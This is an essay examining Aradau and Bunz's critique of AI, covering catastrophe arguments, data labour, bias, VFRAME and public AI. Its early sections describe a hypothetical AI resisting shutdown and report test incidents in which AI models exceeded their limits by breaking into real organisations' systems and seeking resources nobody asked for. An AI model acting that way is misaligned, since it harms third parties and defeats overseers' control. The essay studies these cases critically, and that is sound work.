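More basically, people who worry about catastrophe reply that their argument does not need a human-like machine. Swoboda and colleagues set it out in steps. It is hard to specify exactly what we want, as King Midas discovered when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. A system pursuing almost any goal will also do better if it keeps running and acquires resources, so it may adopt these as intermediate goals although nobody assigned them. If it can also improve itself, it may become far more capable than the people in charge of it. When they notice it doing the wrong thing and try to switch it off, it may resist, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off.

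None of these steps requires consciousness, malice or a wish to rule, and Bostrom himself warns against imagining a superintelligence as a kind of person. Bunz's point in *The Silent Revolution* that machines have no interests therefore doesn't refute the argument. Neither does Rehak's view that AI systems have no agency because people set their purposes from outside, since a purpose people choose can itself cause the harm, as Midas's wish did. The argument does need very capable systems, usually general AI or something beyond it, and each step is open to dispute.

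The charge that catastrophe talk plays down human agency is also only partly fair. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, which makes sense only if people can decide what to build. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks the fear of a doomsday computer is misplaced, gives much the same advice: "don't build one." Aradau and Bunz are more convincing when they say that such talk neglects differences of power among humans. Unlike Midas, who caused his own misfortune, most people have no say in what an AI company builds.

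### Models on real systems

In 2022 this exchange was mostly about hypothetical machines, but by 2026 there were actual incidents to argue about. The AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in three cases its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. The testers had set the models a hacking exercise and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

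One model needed an online account to carry out its plan. The account required an email address, and the email provider required a phone number, so the model tried to get money to buy one, though nobody had asked it to. It failed and found another way. This is a very small example of an intermediate goal that arises from an assigned task. The model didn't need desires of its own to form that goal.

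In July, Anthropic said it had seen no model "pursuing a goal of its own" and mainly blamed its own operations. It grew more critical as it looked further. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, blamed poor operational security but also "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) says the company also walked back a letter to Congress that had attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals.

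Bunz could fairly point out that people created these situations. They left the connection open, ran the models without the usual safeguards and failed to notice for months. But a misconfiguration cannot explain what happened in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the July cases, one model carried on after noting that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison, but the difference suggests that training matters as well as the setting.

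The researchers' vocabulary gives some support to Bunz's criticism. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, plots incidents by how deceptive an agent was and how far it "knowingly" exceeded its instructions. Such words are convenient, and perhaps unavoidable, but they encourage readers to imagine a human-like machine, which the argument does not require.

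An AI model that breaks into a company's systems during a test is still a long way from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low in August 2026, up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October, three METR researchers assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

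Reassurance that rests mainly on limited capability weakens as models improve. In a further *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research and development. This matters for the step in the argument where AI improves itself. Assessing present models now includes asking what the next ones will be able to do, so that question is harder to dismiss as a distraction.

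### What progress has overtaken

The 2022 essay's claim about generality has held up least well. Aradau and Bunz wrote that existing AI applications work only if they target "very specific and narrow areas". This reasonably described facial recognition and most commercial AI at the time, but it does not fit a single model that can both write software and find mathematical proofs. In 2025, Rehak still classed every existing system, including large language models, as domain-specific, and wrote that this was "undoubtedly" correct.

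Their aside that some people would say "yet" therefore needs more attention than they gave it. Suchman's definition of AI as a range of techniques is still accurate, but it is less reassuring than it was, because engineers can now combine those techniques in a single agent that acts on computer systems by itself. Calling that agent "AI", as if there were only one, may be a mistake, but the agent can still do damage.

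Neither the 2022 essay nor the summit comment discusses technical alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The omission matters because much of this work grew out of the fear of catastrophe that Aradau and Bunz criticise. Researchers who read thousands of transcripts to find out why one model stopped and another carried on are studying real, present-day systems, and many of them do so because they take Bostrom's worry seriously.

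## What does she want public debate and policy to attend to instead?

Aradau and Bunz want critics to ask who gains power from an AI system and who does the work behind it. Before a program can learn to recognise a face or a tank, people have to collect thousands of pictures, throw out the bad ones and mark what each one shows. Millions of people, mostly in the Global South, do this work through online platforms for little pay.

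Refugees who do this work face further obstacles. Some cannot collect their wages because PayPal does not operate where they live. In Bangladesh, Rohingya refugees can get a SIM card only on the informal market, because shops require official identification.

Software engineers have more leverage than data labellers, who compete for each task with strangers in other countries. In 2018 over 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to automate the analysis of drone video, and Google later let the contract lapse. Aradau and Bunz complain that the engineers' protests left data labellers as invisible as before.

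### Repairing a system that watches people

Training data also affect which people a system serves badly. The activist Joy Buolamwini found that Faces in the Wild, long a standard test for facial recognition, was 70 per cent male and 80 per cent white. A program could score well on it and still fail on Black women. Deleting race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because a model can use substitutes for it, such as postcodes.

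Aradau and Bunz see a dilemma in using better data to correct bias. Suppose a police system recognises 90 of every 100 white people on a watch list but only 60 of every 100 Black people. Engineers add more Black faces to the training data, and the system now recognises 90 of every 100 in both groups. It is less biased, but the police can now track 50% more Black people. The change may also reduce false matches, which would protect people from wrongful arrest. Whether someone benefits depends on what the police would have done with a correct match.

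One of their examples fits the dilemma poorly. In September 2020, Zoom's virtual background kept removing the head of a professor who was not white, because the software failed to detect it. A program can detect a head without identifying the person, so fixing this fault would not necessarily help anyone identify him.

Aradau and Bunz take much of this evidence from the AI ethics debate, but they depart from its more technical side by doubting that a fairer system is always a better one. They cite the theorist Ramon Amaro, who objects that making systems fairer leaves in place the categories by which machines sort people. People within AI ethics also disagree about this. Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after criticising large language models, has spoken publicly about the same dilemma. Aradau and Bunz give no rule for when to repair a system and when to refuse it. The system's use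 seems to matter most. For example, a program that misses skin cancer on dark skin needs better data, while a camera that identifies passers-by may need to be switched off.

### Teaching a program to find cluster bombs

Their main example of a better use is VFRAME, a computer vision project founded by the artist Adam Harvey. Since 2017 it has worked with Mnemonic, which archives videos from war zones, including Syria. Harvey's group wanted to show that armed forces had used cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, against civilians. An international convention bans these weapons, but Syria, Russia and the United States have not joined it.

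The researchers had to search thousands of hours of video for a munition called the RBK-250. They could not find or pay enough experts to do this, and watching so much violence can traumatise the viewer. A program could do the first search, but it needed training data, and pictures of the RBK-250 were rare.

The group therefore built 3D models of the munition, placed them in simulated war zones and rendered thousands of realistic images of its own. Because the computer had placed each object, the group also had the object's location in every image.

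A program trained on artificial images may learn the quirks of the rendering and then miss real munitions. To check for this, the group ran its model on real videos and picked out good examples from the results by hand. Collaborators and friends drew exact boxes around the munitions. The group then used these labelled images to test models trained on the artificial ones, and repeated the process many times as the program improved.

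Aradau and Bunz see VFRAME as proof that "another AI" is possible. They rely on the philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who distinguished "technics", meaning instruments and techniques, from "technology", the wider social order that organises them and that in his time served domination. He wrote that technics can promote "authoritarianism as well as liberty". The same kind of software can find targets for a drone or help to document a war crime, depending on who chooses the object to detect, makes the data and decides what to do with the result.

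The example supports a modest version of the claim, that a small group can turn the technique against the interests of armed states. Aradau and Bunz don't report how often the model is right, or whether its findings have helped to hold anyone to account. Detecting a bomb casing also doesn't show who dropped the bomb. And the project relied on "some funding" and the help of friends, which makes it an awkward model for anyone who objects to unpaid labour, even if these helpers had chosen the cause.

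Marcuse's own view makes the larger claim harder to defend. He held that interests of domination shape technology while it is being built, not just afterwards. If he was right, giving the systems a new purpose may not be enough, and critics would have to change how people build them.

### How not to be governed like that

Aradau and Bunz call projects like VFRAME a "critical technical practice", a term from the computer scientist Philip Agre. Bunz explains why she needs it in "How Not to Be Governed Like That by Our Digital Technologies", a chapter from the same year. She begins by admitting that she kept her old email addresses after someone she knew moved to a service secured against state eavesdropping, even though she shared the outrage about surveillance.

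Her title comes from a 1978 lecture by the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described critique as the art of "not being governed like that and at that cost". Foucault thought that power always meets resistance. For example, a soldier can refuse an officer's order. Bunz argues that calculation breaks this link between power and resistance.

An insurer's program might raise a driver's premium because people with similar phone habits have had more accidents. The driver's own data started the calculation, but the pattern came from millions of other people, so deleting an app in protest would not change it. Bunz calls the resulting profile a "digital subject", a term she borrows from the media theorist Olga Goriunova. The profile sets the premium even though it is neither the driver nor a portrait of the driver. The calculation hides the power exercised over the driver, who cannot tell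 what to refuse.

Bunz supports this with surveys. In 2014, 91 per cent of Americans agreed that people had lost control over how companies collect their personal information. After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government, only 18 per cent said they had changed how they used email to any great extent. She also points again to Google, which still had a larger share of searches in Germany than in the United States, where people were less worried.

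The surveys show that worried people often carry on as before, but they don't establish that calculation is the reason. People also stay on Facebook because their friends are there. A driver who cannot change the pattern may still be able to challenge the decision. At a 2017 House of Lords committee hearing where Bunz also gave evidence, the lawyer Sandra Wachter said that a new data protection bill would let people ask for an automated decision to be reconsidered.

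Bunz expects little from individual refusal, so she wants critics to intervene earlier, while engineers are still developing a system. Agre had tried this from inside AI research. His colleagues pictured intelligence as a mind that makes a plan and then carries it out. Agre began writing down small "hassles" in his daily life, such as cutlery that kept slipping into the waste disposal unit while he washed up. Each description raised more questions, and he came to think that the field had started from the wrong idea of intelligence. He concluded that most activity is routine interaction with a familiar world, in which people improvise.

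Agre didn't think he could break cleanly with the field's methods. He recommended treating a technical difficulty as a possible symptom of a deeper confusion, and staying in conversation with researchers whose views he found "wildly mistaken", which he admitted was the hardest part. Bunz turns his approach into questions for any system: why have engineers configured the calculation this way, what situations does it produce, and which ones does it leave out? She argues that people outside computer science should ask these questions throughout development, not only when a company wants its finished product tested. They need some technical understanding to do this.

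Agre, however, was an AI researcher with access to the laboratory. When an outsider asks Bunz's questions, a company can decline to answer. Her chapter makes this problem harder to solve by concluding that resistance "informed by politics will come to nothing". The surveys give this claim some support if she means a lone user defying a master, but it is too strong as a general statement and hard to reconcile with her own appeals to Parliament.

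### Data in public hands

In *Submission to House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Bunz asked the government to plan the creation of large, high-quality datasets and to identify the sectors that most needed them. She also wanted it to give businesses reasons to share data and reduce Britain's "algorithmic dependence" on American products. She said in CAMRI's *Dr Mercedes Bunz presents AI research* (2017), a news item from her research institute at the time, that for AI, data "is indeed the new oil".

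Bunz gave evidence to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 31 October 2017. According to its *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, she argued that one person's data are rarely worth much, but a collective dataset can be very valuable. She said the state already held excellent data on health and transport and should take responsibility for using them in the public interest. She wanted different rules for different data. Transport records might go to the highest bidder, but health records should go to the most interesting research.

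Her own example showed that patients can be poorly protected even when their data are in public hands. She praised a project in which DeepMind, Google's AI company, learned to recognise eye disease from patient records at Moorfields Eye Hospital. She said the records covered 1.6 million patients, but that figure belonged to a different DeepMind project, with the Royal Free hospital trust in London. Later in the session the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said that the Royal Free trust had neither consulted her office nor anonymised the records of those 1.6 million patients.

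Bunz's argument was weaker on bias. She suggested that a government that helped make datasets could keep prejudice out of them. Baroness Grender asked why anyone should trust the government with this, given its slow progress on equal pay, and called the approach passive. Bunz replied that researchers were developing ways to test datasets, and that the authorities often failed to enforce existing laws.

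She also said that the competition over language processing was "nearly decided" in favour of Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM, and that Britain could no longer compete. She was right that competing would take a great deal of money, but her list did not include OpenAI, which released ChatGPT five years later.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018) the following April. According to *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the committee warned against a few technology giants monopolising AI but saw no need for a dedicated regulator. The warning matches Bunz's evidence but may not have come from her, since a committee member had raised monopolies at the hearing before she did.

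She and the committee also discussed data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people it comes from. In 2022 a minister cited pilot schemes for health and community data (Parallel Parliament, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2022).

### A choir tries out a data trust

Bunz later helped test such a trust through art. In 2019 King's College London and Serpentine, a London gallery, set up the Creative AI Lab to study how artists work with AI, including the datasets and tools that visitors never see. In 2024 she won a fellowship from BRAID, a publicly funded programme on responsible AI, to examine how a gallery's experiments could inform government policy. King's College London's *Dr Mercedes Bunz awarded AHRC's BRAID Fellowship* (2024) announced workshops, a conference and a report with Serpentine.

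*Why technology needs artists* (Andrews and Hawcroft, 2025) includes an essay in which Bunz and the Serpentine curator Eva Jäger address much the same question. They discuss *The Call* (2024), an exhibition by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, who trained an AI model on the voices of choirs. The singers collectively own the dataset and decide how others may use the model through a trustee they elect.

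This partly answers the problem in Bunz's chapter, because a whole choir can bargain even though one singer's withdrawal hardly changes the model. Jäger and Bunz report that the experiment also exposed the limits of laws built around individual rights. They conclude that cultural institutions can act as trusted intermediaries between the public and AI developers.

They are describing their own project, and a choir is an easy case. Singers know one another and agree on what they are making, unlike a health service's patients. Herndon and Dryhurst themselves say they chose a relatively safe setting to practise in. Officials and technology companies came to hear the results, and a government department invited Serpentine to give evidence on data trusts, which shows interest but not adoption. A report by another BRAID fellow, Oonagh Murphy, also found the cultural sector well placed to influence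 policy, according to Goldsmiths' *Report reveals creative engagement with AI*.

### Can public AI compete?

Bunz now argues for public AI, meaning models, data and computing provided or governed for the public rather than only by private companies. The show notes for her podcast episode with Matusek, *Mercedes Bunz*, describe public AI and open datasets as her answer to corporate dominance. Her 2026 re:publica biography lists how to advance public AI among her current subjects.

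The British government has moved closer to her position on data. In February 2026 it told Parliament that it treats public sector data as a "strategic national asset" and had delivered six of its plan's seven recommendations on data, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of what it delivered was only guidance. A year earlier, the Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025) had found public data fragmented and slow to access.

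Open data alone will not weaken the largest companies, which can use the same datasets and have far more computing power. Stanford University's AI Index estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. Few public bodies could pay that for a model that might be out of date within a year. Serpentine's team told The Art Newspaper that it accepts partnerships with large companies if the terms benefit the public (*The art world's AI dilemma*, 2024).

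A public body can build on existing models, however. The best downloadable ones, such as China's Kimi, are not far behind the best commercial ones, and a hospital or a library can run such a model on its own computers and adapt it. But downloading a model gives users no say in how the developer builds the next one, and a country that relies on Kimi depends on China instead of the United States.

Apertus is closer to what Bunz wants. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025 and openly documented its training data. It did not match the best commercial models, but it showed that public institutions can build a large language model. Public AI therefore looks realistic for particular services, such as health research or smaller languages, but much less so for competing with the most advanced models.

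Many harms would remain even if AI became publicly owned and open. The Metropolitan Police is a public body, but its facial recognition is still surveillance. A publicly owned AI agent could break into other organisations' computers, as Anthropic's models did in testing. Openness makes some dangers harder to control, because a developer cannot recall a downloaded model or stop people from removing its safeguards. Public ownership could do more about low wages for data labellers and secrecy about training data, if governments chose to fund higher wages and publish the records.

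In *The technologies of all dead generations*, the writer Ben Tarnoff supports experiments with public and cooperative ownership but is wary of the "sense of relief" when people move from critique to creation. His worry applies to Bunz's programme, because people who have spent years building a fairer, publicly owned recognition system will find it hard to conclude that nobody should use it.
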